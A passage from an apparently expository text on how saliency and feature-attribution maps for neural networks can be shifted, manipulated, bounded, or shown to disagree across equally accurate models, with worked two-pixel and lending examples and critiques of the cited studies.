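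### A shift that the first layer cancels

One of the earliest experiments used a change that ought to make no difference. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, added the same image $m$ to every input, much as developers do when they shift the range of brightness values before training. They then built a second network that cancels the shift in its first layer. If a unit in the original network computes $w\cdot x+b$, the matching unit gets the bias $b-w\cdot m$, so that

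$$w\cdot(x+m)+(b-w\cdot m)=w\cdot x+b.$$

All later layers receive the same values as before. The two networks have the same weights and make the same predictions, but their first-layer biases differ, so the model is not strictly fixed.

In the two-pixel model from the start, the cat logit is $3x_1+x_2$ and the image is $(0.2,\ 0.9)$. If brightness runs from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, the image becomes $(-0.8,\ -0.1)$ and the formula for the logit becomes $3x_1+x_2+4$, which still equals 1.5. The gradient is still $(3,\ 1)$, but gradient times input changes from $(0.6,\ 0.9)$ to $(-2.4,\ -0.1)$.

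Kindermans and colleagues made the same change to MNIST. Their network, which had three layers of 1,024 units, was 98.3% accurate with either input range. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same, but the maps from gradient times input, LRP, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero changed. SmoothGrad maps changed whenever the underlying method's maps did.

The result for Integrated Gradients comes from the baseline. Zero is black in the original range and white in the shifted one, so Integrated Gradients compares the digit with a different image in each network. When both networks used a black baseline, the maps were identical. In the two-pixel model, the baseline $(-1,\ -1)$ restores the scores $(0.6,\ 0.9)$.

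They then chose the shift to produce a particular picture. To give pixel $i$ the score $\hat s_i$ under gradient times input, they set

$$m_i=\frac{\hat s_i}{\partial f/\partial x_i}-x_i$$

and limited each value to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit remained visible. With a hand-drawn cat as the target, the cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients, even with a black baseline. It did not appear with PatternAttribution, a method that uses the covariance between a unit's inputs and its output. Adding a constant does not change a covariance.

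Kindermans and colleagues concede that anyone who looked at the maps would notice the cat. The experiment is also less damaging to Integrated Gradients than it seems. Their black baseline was a uniform image of the darkest value, but after the shift, an originally black image looks like $m$. Using $m$ as the baseline would give back the original map, because $(x+m)-m=x$. The two networks are different functions of their inputs, so implementation invariance does not require equal maps. The experiment does show that nobody can interpret these maps without knowing the baseline and how the developer prepared the data.

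### Small changes that reorder the pixels

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, left the whole network alone. For each image $x$, they searched for a small change $\delta$ that would alter the map $I$ as much as possible:

$$\max_\delta\ D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{with every }|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\text{ and the same predicted class}$$

They used three versions of $D$. The first lowers the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, the second moves the map's centre of mass, and the third raises the scores in a chosen region. Heo and colleagues used similar penalties to adjust the model's weights during training, whereas this search adjusts the image.

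The main test used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. The maps came from the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT is a relative of LRP that measures the difference between each unit's value and its value for a reference image. No pixel changed by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255. In one photograph, the highlight moved from a trailer truck to the cloud above it, but the network still classified the image as "trailer truck".

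For comparison, Ghorbani and colleagues also raised or lowered every pixel by 8 levels at random. With each of the three methods, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. Chance would give about 2% in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so the maps kept some of their content. Ghorbani and colleagues note that the maps' overall shape did not change much. Ordinary noise is therefore enough to make individual pixel scores unreliable, even when the highlighted region is stable. Changes designed to alter the heatmap had a much larger effect and also moved the highlighted region. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

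### A cat's heatmap on a photograph of a dog

Two years later, researchers could choose the new map in advance. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered an image $x$ to minimise

$$\lVert h(x_{\text{adv}})-h^t\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert g(x_{\text{adv}})-g(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered image, $h$ its map, $h^t$ the target map and $g$ the network's output. The second term keeps all the class probabilities close to their original values, which is stricter than keeping the predicted class.

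They tested six methods on VGG-16: the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, PatternAttribution, and the form of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. For each method, they ran the search on 100 random ImageNet photographs, with the map of another random photograph as the target. One altered picture of a dog produced the map of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. By all three similarity measures, the new maps closely resembled their targets and the altered photographs closely resembled the originals. Results were similar for ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, and the search also worked on CIFAR-10.

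A single network can thus show nearly the same heatmap for a dog and a cat while classifying both correctly. This is true even for Guided Backpropagation, whose map hardly changed in Nie and colleagues' panda test. The alteration in that test did not target the map, and a heatmap that is stable under such a change can still be altered by one designed to do so.

### Why a tiny step can turn the gradient

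The images that give a network the same output form a surface in the space of all images. For images with only two pixels, this surface is a contour line, like a line of equal height on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to the contour, so where the contour bends sharply, a short step along it can change the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output.

ReLU units produce the sharpest possible bends. Take the function

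$$g(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

which equals the larger of the two pixel values. Its contours are right-angled corners. At $(0.501,\ 0.500)$ and at $(0.500,\ 0.501)$ the output is 0.501, but the gradient is $(1,\ 0)$ at the first point and $(0,\ 1)$ at the second. Changing each pixel by 0.001 has moved the whole map from one pixel to the other.

The softplus function is a smooth version of ReLU:

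$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

For large $\beta$ it is almost identical to ReLU, and for small $\beta$ it rounds off the corner. Replacing ReLU in the example gives these gradients:

| Unit | At (0.501, 0.500) | At (0.500, 0.501) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Softplus, β = 1,000 | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.269, 0.731) |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) |
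| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.500, 0.500) | (0.500, 0.500) |

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version for softplus networks. Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at $p$, scaled to length 1. For two nearby images $p$ and $p_0$ with the same output,

$$\lVert n(p)-n(p_0)\rVert\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta\,C\,d(p,p_0),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, $d$ is the distance along the surface and $C$ depends on the weights. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lowers the limit on how far the map can turn. As $\beta$ grows and softplus approaches ReLU, the limit becomes infinite. The distance along a curved surface can also be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two almost identical images may be far apart in the sense that matters here.

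The number of pixels matters as well. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a score $S=q(w\cdot x)$, where $q$ is a curved function. If every input changes by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, each entry of the gradient changes by the proportion

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1\,\frac{q''(w\cdot x)}{q'(w\cdot x)},$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length 1 spread evenly over $D$ inputs, this sum is $\sqrt D$. That is 28 for an MNIST image and 388 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 colour values, so the same change per pixel has about 14 times the effect. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 images were indeed more resistant than the larger ImageNet photographs.

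This model explains the role of size but not how the heatmap's pattern can change. Its gradient entries all change by the same proportion, so the heatmap looks the same once the software rescales it. The step that changes the gradient also changes the score. Deeper networks have neither restriction. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that most changed the map was largely perpendicular to the one that most changed the prediction.

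### Altering images without access to the network

The searches above need the network's gradients. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) uses only the network's predictions and heatmaps, and changes each image in a single step. It takes a photograph that the network confidently assigns to the class it ranked second for the original image, then faintly blends that photograph's highest-scoring colour values into the original.

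The experiment used photographs from 500 ImageNet classes and measured the total absolute change in the scores as a percentage of the original total. The table gives the results for blending in 3% of the second photograph at a tenth of its positively scored values. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images.

| Network | Method | Blended image | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
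| ResNet-18 | Gradient | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Integrated Gradients | 40.7% | 38.7% |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Gradient | 49.8% | 23.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Integrated Gradients | 37.9% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 71.9% | 31.5% |

The network's confidence in its original answer changed by about 1 percentage point on average. On the vision transformer, blending changed the maps at least twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18, blending had little advantage over noise, and with only 1% of the values blended in, noise changed the Integrated Gradients map more (17.5% against 14.0%). Pesce and colleagues therefore have good evidence that transformer maps are easy to disturb, but weaker evidence that their method in particular disturbs the ResNet maps. Their measure also counts changes that nobody would see. For example, doubling every score counts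 as a 100% change, though the rescaled picture stays the same.

### CLIP and audio detectors

A CLIP heatmap shows how closely each patch of an image matches a text such as "bench". Babadi and Karimipour altered images so that the patches matched another text, such as "ground", while the representation of the whole image still matched "bench". To measure the effect, they took all the patches that ranked highest before or after the change and calculated the fraction that ranked highest both times. A score of 1 means that the highest-ranked patches were the same before and after.

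| Images | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.487 | 0.450 | 0.551 |
| MS-COCO | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.583 |
| Flickr30k | 0.841 | 0.867 | 0.727 |

These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that the maps "can be arbitrarily manipulated". A score of 0.487 means about 65% of the top patches remained on top, and for Flickr30k with ViT-B/32 the share was about 93%. In a test of the objective's separate parts, removing the term meant to move the heatmap lowered the score from 0.786 to 0.724, which is the opposite of the paper's claim about that term.

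The small changes in probability do not by themselves show that the predictions stayed the same. They averaged at most 0.004, but in the same paper, ordinary attacks that did change the predicted label changed the probabilities by at most 0.0061, and sometimes by only 0.0014. The similarity between the representations of the original and altered images is more informative. It was above 0.95 for all three models on MS-COCO, but only about 0.81 for two of them on ImageNet, where the maps had moved furthest. The MS-COCO results are therefore more convincing evidence that a map can move while the model's response to the image stays nearly the same.

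Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, studied detectors of artificially generated music. These networks process a spectrogram, an image of a recording's frequencies over time, and a heatmap can mark the sounds that suggest a fake. They altered 100 recordings and computed Grad-CAM and LRP maps for three detectors. A limit on brightness changes makes little sense for sound, so they penalised added noise wherever it exceeded the level the recording would mask for a human listener.

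This kept the sound quality high. The median score on PESQ, an automated measure of sound quality with a maximum of 4.5, was between 3.77 and 4.43 for the three detectors, compared with 2.76 to 2.84 for a method that ignored audibility. Dense music such as rock and electronic tracks was easier to manipulate than sparse classical recordings, which mask less noise.

The paper's average heatmaps look distorted and more diffuse after the changes. Kitłowski and colleagues compared the detectors using a single score that combined how far the map moved, whether the prediction stayed the same and how good the recording still sounded. They report only ranks based on this score. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer was the easiest to manipulate, with a mean rank of 3.00, and SpecTTTra, which tracks patterns over long stretches of a recording, was the hardest, with 7.83. Because ranks don't show how far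 any map moved, the study shows that the weakness extends to sound but not how large it is.

### Smoothing the map

The curvature explanation suggests a simple repair. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the ReLU network for predictions but replaced its ReLU units with softplus units when computing the map. Setting the softplus parameter $\beta$ to about 1 worked well. As they lowered $\beta$ on a manipulated image, the original map reappeared for all six methods.

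SmoothGrad has much the same effect. For a network with one unit, averaging the ReLU gradient over a suitable distribution of noise provably gives exactly the softplus gradient. The noise moves some samples across the ReLU's corner and leaves others on the original side, so the average gradient changes gradually. SmoothGrad usually needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, and the softplus version needs one. Searches aimed directly at the smoothed maps were much less successful, but smoothing did not make manipulation impossible.

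But a smoothed map describes a network that nobody uses for predictions. In the two-pixel example, the function with $\beta=1$ outputs about 1.19 instead of 0.501, and its map gives each pixel half the credit, even though the ReLU version responds only to the first pixel at that image. Dombrowski and colleagues also observe that gradient maps become more like those of LRP and Guided Backpropagation as $\beta$ falls. Those methods hardly distinguish between classes, so a smoothed map should have to pass its own randomization test.

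### Training for stable maps

A developer can instead train a network to have less curvature. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski and colleagues combine three measures: softplus units, weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights), and a penalty on the Hessian, the matrix of the output's second derivatives. If the Hessian's size never exceeds $H^*$, then

$$\lVert h(x)-h(x_{\text{adv}})\rVert\le H^*L,$$

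where $h$ is the gradient map and $L$ the length of the path between the two images. In the two-pixel example with $\beta=100$, $H^*$ is 50 and $L$ is about 0.0014, so the map can change by at most 0.071. That is almost exactly how much it does change. Unlike the earlier theorem, this bound allows the output to change as well.

Computing the full Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel, so they estimate its size from random combinations of its rows, which takes only two passes per sample.

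They tested the approach by adding random noise to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the brightness range. The table shows the average correlation between the maps before and after the noise was added.

| Network | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
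| Trained for stability | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

All the maps became more stable, but random noise is a much milder test than a search for the most damaging change. Stability is also a poor substitute for fidelity, since a map that never changed would score 1. Guided Backpropagation and this form of LRP were the most stable on the ordinary network (first row), and they are among the methods whose maps depend least on the class.

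Moderate settings reduced accuracy only slightly, and some weight decay improved it. Accuracy fell sharply with strong weight decay and slightly when $\beta$ was below 5. It also fell with a heavy Hessian penalty.

A small change in the scores can still reorder them. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, show two altered versions of one image's map. The version closer to the original in overall distance shared only 36% of its top 50 features with it, while the more distant one shared 92%. Readers mostly look at the top features, so the researchers also train the network to widen the gap $h_{ij}$ between the score of a top feature $i$ and that of a lower-ranked feature $j$. They estimate that, for changes of up to $\varepsilon$, the average gap remains at least

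$$h_{ij}-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\lVert H_i-H_j\rVert,$$

where $H_i$ and $H_j$ are the features' rows of the Hessian. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a difference between the rows of 1, a gap of 0.20 leaves at least 0.15. A gap of 0.01 could become −0.04, which would reverse the order. Reducing curvature is therefore not enough when two features have nearly equal scores.

The alternative is adversarial training, which searches for a damaging change to each training image and then trains on the changed image. With a 100-step search, training takes roughly 100 times as much computation as it does with the penalty. Chen and colleagues report that their networks had more stable rankings than adversarially trained ones and kept their accuracy. But the penalty favors networks in which a few features clearly outscore the rest. It may change what the network relies on, as Chefer and colleagues' heatmap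 penalty did, so the stable map belongs to a different model from the one the developer would otherwise have trained.

### What the guarantees cover

The Hessian bound is mathematically guaranteed, but it can be too loose to be useful. Dombrowski and colleagues calculate it for fully connected networks by multiplying the sizes of all the weight matrices, with most of them squared in the largest terms. For five layers whose matrices each have a size of 10, the largest term is $10^{10}$ times the maximum second derivative of the activation function. A bound that large puts no practical limit on how much the heatmap can change, although lowering it during training still helps.

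The formula for the gap is less strict than the word "provable" suggests. It uses only the Hessian at the original image, so it is accurate only if the curvature changes little nearby. It also describes the average gap along the path to the altered image, so two features can still swap places at the end even if the average stays positive. The limits that Wicker and colleagues calculate for a particular network come closer to what an auditor would need.

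Other defences change only the explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues mention combining several attribution methods, which often makes manipulation harder, and projecting the heatmap onto the data manifold, a method Anders and colleagues developed for altered models.

### Whether the map should have stayed the same

A changed map is an error only if the network still treats the image in the same way, an objection Ghorbani and colleagues raise to their own title. A gradient map describes the network's response at one image, and it is correct both before and after the image is altered. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the maps to the network and write that the attribution methods are not "broken".

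This is right for the plain gradient. In the example where the output is the larger of two pixel values, only the first pixel affects the output at $(0.501,\ 0.500)$ and only the second does at $(0.500,\ 0.501)$. The two maps differ even though the output is the same, and both are accurate. But the first map does not show that the second pixel is irrelevant to images of this kind. A doctor or a loan officer usually wants to know which features matter across similar cases, and a map that reverses after an invisible change cannot show that.

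The defence is weaker for methods that do not compute true gradients, such as Guided Backpropagation, because their maps can change without any change in how the output responds. For the blended images of Pesce and colleagues, though, part of the change in the map may be justified, because the altered image does contain traces of another class.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, propose to separate the network's instability from the attribution method's. Existing tests treat two images as similar if their pixels are similar, but the network may disagree. In one of their examples, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel caused about half of the altered images to be misclassified, and noise of 0.06 caused 85% to be. They count an altered image $\tilde x$ as similar to $x$ only if the logit $F_y$ of the predicted class also stays close:

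$$|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_2\le\rho$$

They measure robustness as the average distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of such images. To find these images, they train a separate generator for each input to produce images that resemble the original and keep its class and approximate logit. They apply the measure to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, with an accurate and a deliberately undertrained network for each, to check whether the result depends on how good the network is.

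Requiring similar outputs is an improvement, but a model can produce similar outputs for different reasons. The two images in the two-pixel example have exactly the same output, and the measure would penalise the gradient for correctly showing that a different pixel determines the output in each. The logit can also stay the same while the probabilities change. Kiourti and colleagues set $\delta$ high in their experiments to include as many similar images as possible, which makes the condition little stricter than requiring the same predicted class. Like the correlation in the noise test, the measure gives a perfect score to a map that never changes, so it can be useful only alongside a test of whether the map depends on the model.

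## Untampered models with equal attributions and different behaviour

A heatmap can also mislead when nobody has altered the model or the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that Integrated Gradients, SHAP and similar methods can give the same scores for two models that respond to a feature in opposite ways. SHAP computes Shapley values by switching features between the input and a set of reference inputs and averaging the changes in the output.

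### One score for rising and falling functions

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the output for the input $x$ and the average output for the reference inputs $X'$:

$$\sum_j\phi_j(f,x)=f(x)-\mathbb E[f(X')]$$

With a single reference input, this is the completeness property of Integrated Gradients. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the models' scores. In Integrated Gradients and SHAP, if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, $f(x)=\sum_jf_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Completeness then fixes that score:

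$$\phi_j(f,x)=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb E[f_j(X'_j)]$$

The score depends on the function's values at the input and at the reference inputs, not on whether the function is rising or falling at the input.

Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's savings, $x$, and the applicant has savings of 1. With a reference value of 0, four possible functions give these results:

| Function | Score for savings | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
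|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 1.21 |
| $4x-3x^2$ | 1 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.77 |
| $\min(2x,\ 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $3x^2-3x$ | 0 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.33 |

Saving a little more helps the applicant under the first function, hurts them under the second and makes no difference under the third, but savings get a score of 1 under all three. Under the fourth function the score is 0, although the output is more sensitive to savings than under the first.

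Integrated Gradients gives the two functions the same attribution because it averages the gradient between 0 and 1. The first function's gradient rises from 0 to 2 and the second's falls from 4 to −2, so both average 1. Averaging removes the difference between their gradients at the applicant's actual savings, which would have distinguished the two functions.

The same thing can happen in an image with thousands of pixels. The second function minus the first is $4x(1-x)$, which has a score of zero. If the baseline is black and pixel $j$ is white in the photograph, adding $4x_j(1-x_j)$ to a network's output leaves the entire Integrated Gradients map unchanged but lowers the output's slope with respect to that pixel by 4.

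The plain gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. It correctly gives 2 for the first function and −2 for the second, but it describes only the effect of very small changes in the input.

### A test between two hypotheses

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a statistical test. One hypothesis, $H_0$, might be that the output rises when the feature increases slightly, and the other, $H_1$, that it falls. The tester sees the scores and has to choose. The test's specificity is the probability of a correct answer when $H_0$ is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of a correct answer when $H_1$ is true. Both refer to the worst case among the models that fit the hypothesis. For a complete and linear method,

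$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le1.$$

The first two functions in the table show why. Their scores are equal, so any rule based on the scores has to treat them alike. If the rule answers "falls" with probability $p$, it is right about the falling function with probability $p$ and about the rising one with probability $1-p$. These probabilities add up to 1, so the worst-case probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin without looking at the scores also gives a total of 1.

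The result requires a moderately rich class of models, in which a function's behaviour near the input can vary while its values elsewhere compensate. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not, because their slope is the same everywhere. If a feature in a linear model is 1 unit above its reference value and has an attribution score of 1, the model's slope for that feature must be 1.

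The same reasoning applies to algorithmic recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision, and to finding spurious features, such as a watermark that a classifier has learned to rely on. In both cases, the user wants to know how the output would respond to a change in the input, and the same attribution scores may be compatible with different responses.

A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often trained networks behave this way. A network whose output rises steadily from the baseline to the input would not have this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight datasets. Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did little better than guessing at recourse and at identifying spurious features, so the difficulty extends beyond functions constructed for a proof. But the experiments concern particular tasks, and a method that fails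 at recourse may still correctly divide up the difference in output between an input and its baseline.

### Asking the model directly

The paper's positive result is that a tester with a precise question can often answer it by running the model on suitable inputs. To find out whether slightly higher savings would help the applicant, the tester can evaluate the model at 1 and 1.1. These two evaluations distinguish the first three functions in the table, while Integrated Gradients gives all three the same score.

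Testing many combinations of changes takes more work. If a harmful response occurs in at least a fraction $p$ of the inputs near $x$, then $n$ random queries there all miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.01$, 459 queries are enough to find it with at least 99% probability. For $p=0.001$, it takes about 4,600, which is still feasible for most credit models. A photograph has thousands of pixels, so harmful combinations may be a far smaller fraction of the possible changes. The tester then has to ask a narrower question, such as whether removing a watermark changes the prediction.

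Direct queries show a model's output only for the inputs tested. Evaluating the lender's model at savings of 1.1 does not show how it treats savings of 5, or an applicant with a different income. The tester also has to choose changes that keep the input realistic.

### Networks that predict equally well

The four functions in the table give different outputs near the input, so enough queries can distinguish them. Developers more often have to choose between models that perform equally well on all their data. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

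A Rashomon set contains all models whose error is close to the best achievable. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, define it for a class of models $\mathcal F$, a loss $L$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ as

$$\mathcal R_\varepsilon=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ L(f)\le L^*+\varepsilon\},$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest loss of any model in the class. If the loss is the error rate, the best network is 93% accurate and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, every network with an accuracy of at least 92% belongs to the set. Definitions vary. According to *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), most researchers judge the models on unseen data, but some include any model that fits the training data closely enough.

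Nobody can list all the networks in such a set, so Apicella and colleagues sampled it. For each dataset and training setting, they trained 100 networks that differed only in their random initial weights, in the order of the training data, in which units dropout temporarily switched off during training, or in all three. The image classifiers were ResNet-20 networks. When all three sources varied and training used batches of 32 images, accuracy averaged 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and 93.1% on Fashion-MNIST, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points.

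The networks had similar accuracy but made different predictions. For up to half the CIFAR-10 test images, at least two networks in the set predicted different classes. On Fashion-MNIST, the figure was usually below 20%. This measure is strict, since an image counts even if only one of 100 networks differs from the rest.

Apicella and colleagues compared explanations only between networks that predicted the same class for the same input. They made maps with the gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP, and measured what share of the highest-scoring features each pair of maps had in common. The maps still differed. On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap more than changing the data order or dropout. The differences between these sources of randomness were smaller for images. Including less accurate networks hardly changed the overlap between image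 maps.

Attribution maps can differ enough between networks to matter in practice. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between the maps of networks trained with different random seeds. The correlation was 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the recording should matter. The study connects this to implementation invariance, but equally accurate networks may compute different functions, so their maps may legitimately differ.

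Larger differences can arise between types of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 pairwise comparisons on 24 datasets, using only cases where the models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP scores was below 0.5. Models of the same type tended to have similar explanations, while tree-based and linear models often did not. In one illustration, a tree-based model and a linear model both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the tree-based model's explanation puts prior convictions first and the linear model's puts age first.

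A linear model's SHAP score for a feature is its weight times the feature's distance from the average, so it cannot depend on the other features. A tree-based model can learn, for example, that experience matters more for people with more education, and its SHAP scores reflect this. Thackshanaramana counts two models as equivalent if they assign the same labels, but the same label can come from very different model outputs. The results therefore show that models that assign the same labels can have different SHAP explanations, but not that SHAP gives different explanations to identical functions.

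### Whether the maps can tell the models apart

Two equally accurate networks with different maps may rely on different evidence, or they may use the same evidence on real data and differ only in how they respond to off-manifold inputs. Such a difference can change a map without changing any prediction on real data. Apicella and colleagues caution that low agreement between maps does not prove that the networks work differently. They recommend reporting an average map only with a measure of how much the individual maps vary. Without that measure, readers may infer a consensus that doesn't exist. The average may also not describe any of the networks.

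No single ranking of the features can be right for every member of such a set. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this, with a computer-checked proof, for sets of equally good models that rank two features in opposite orders. Strongly correlated features make such sets likely. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal in all the data, the models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ make nearly the same predictions, but one uses only the first feature and the other only the second. A ranking that is faithful to both models has to put $x_1$ above $x_2$ for one and below it for the other. It can be the same for both only if it leaves the order of the two features open. (The paper calls a ranking complete if it decides every such pair, which has nothing to do with the completeness of Integrated Gradients.)

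A good way of evaluating maps should therefore not favour the same map for every model. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, turn this into one of three principles for scores that measure the quality of explanations:

- **Local contextualization:** the score should not always favour the same explanation when the input changes.
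- **Model relativism:** the score should not always favour the same explanation when the model changes, particularly if the new model makes similar predictions in a different way.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** the score should stay the same if only the model's response to off-manifold inputs changes.

Many existing scores compare an explanation with one "correct" answer, which for photographs is often a region that a person has marked. Suppose the marked region is a boat, and one network recognises the boat by its hull while another recognises it by the water around it. An accurate map for the second network would score badly. An attribution method that drew the boat's outline without using either network could get a perfect score on both, but it would fail the randomization test.

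For linear models, researchers commonly score explanations against the model's weights. The weights at least depend on the model, but many scores compare only the order and signs of the features. Rawal and colleagues give the example of two models with weights $(0.7,\ 0.3)$ and $(0.5,\ 0.3)$. Any explanation that gives both features positive attributions, with the first larger than the second, gets full marks for both models. Their longer earlier paper, *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025), also gives the example of weights $(0.99,\ 0.01)$ and $(0.99,\ 0.98)$. The same explanations get full marks for both of these models, although the second feature hardly matters in one and matters almost as much as the first in the other.

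The linear example is weaker than the one with photographs because the problem comes from comparing ranks, and a score that compared the proportions of the weights would distinguish all these models. It is also reasonable for a linear model's gradient explanation to be the same for every input. For deep networks, however, a finer measure would not help, because nobody has a list of correct scores to compare with.

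### Predicting the model's output from the highlighted features

Rawal and colleagues propose a score that needs no correct answer. They call it AXE, for ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation. It measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output. The procedure for each input is:

1. Take the $n$ features with the largest absolute scores in the explanation.
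2. Find the $k$ inputs in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the original input from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Check the result against the model's actual output.

AXE is the share of inputs for which the prediction matches the model's own prediction, not the true label, so the model's mistakes count as behaviour to be explained.

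The 2025 paper illustrates this with four clusters of data centred on $(2,\ 2)$, $(-2,\ 2)$, $(-2,\ -2)$ and $(2,\ -2)$. The model predicts 1 if the first feature is positive and 0 otherwise. Take an input at $(2,\ 2)$. If the explanation ranks the first feature highest, the neighbours come from the two clusters on the right, where the model always predicts 1, and AXE is close to 1. If it ranks the second feature highest, the neighbours come from the two upper clusters, where the model predicts 1 in the right cluster and 0 in the left, and AXE is about 0.5.

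A sensitivity score is similar to a deletion test but works less well on this example. It adds random noise to the top-ranked feature and measures how much the prediction changes. Small noise never moves the first feature from 2 to below 0, so both explanations score zero. Larger noise gives them different scores but creates more inputs unlike the data.

In a second example, a network predicts that a patient has diabetes, and four attribution methods give conflicting explanations. With $n=4$ and $k=5$, AXE is 0.4 for the gradient (two of the five neighbours have the same prediction), 0.6 for LIME (three), 0.8 for Integrated Gradients (four) and 1.0 for SHAP (all five). These scores come from one patient and are not a general ranking of the methods.

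The published algorithm allows an input to count as its own neighbour. With $k=1$, each input would be its own nearest neighbour and every explanation would score perfectly, so a tester should exclude each input from its own list of neighbours. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) uses a related approach that avoids this problem. It computes the explanations on training data, builds a predictor from them alone, and measures how well this predictor reproduces the model's output on separate test data.

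### The 100% detection rate

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten combinations of model and dataset, using three tabular datasets: German Credit, which concerns loans, and COMPAS and Communities and Crime, which concern criminal justice. The models decided by gender or race on real data, but an adversary had designed them so that LIME or SHAP would highlight harmless features instead.

The researchers wrote their own explanations instead of using those that LIME and SHAP produced, each naming one feature as the most important. The correct explanation named gender or race, the false ones named a harmless feature that the adversary wanted to highlight, and a third group named other features. To pass, a score had to average higher for the correct explanation than for each false one. The table gives the range of AXE scores across the models, with $n=1$.

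| Dataset | Gender or race | Adversary's chosen features | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.990–1.000 | 0.680–0.690 | 0.617–0.622 |
| COMPAS | 0.956–0.992 | 0.731–0.761 | 0.527–0.534 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.955–1.000 | 0.755–0.765 | 0.781–0.793 |

AXE passed in all ten cases, which is the 100% detection rate that Rawal and colleagues report. They compared it with two sensitivity scores, which measure how much the output changes when the tester alters certain features. The score for the most important features failed in three cases, and the score for the least important features failed in seven. Both involve altering inputs in much the same way as LIME and SHAP do, so a model that behaves differently on altered inputs can mislead them too.

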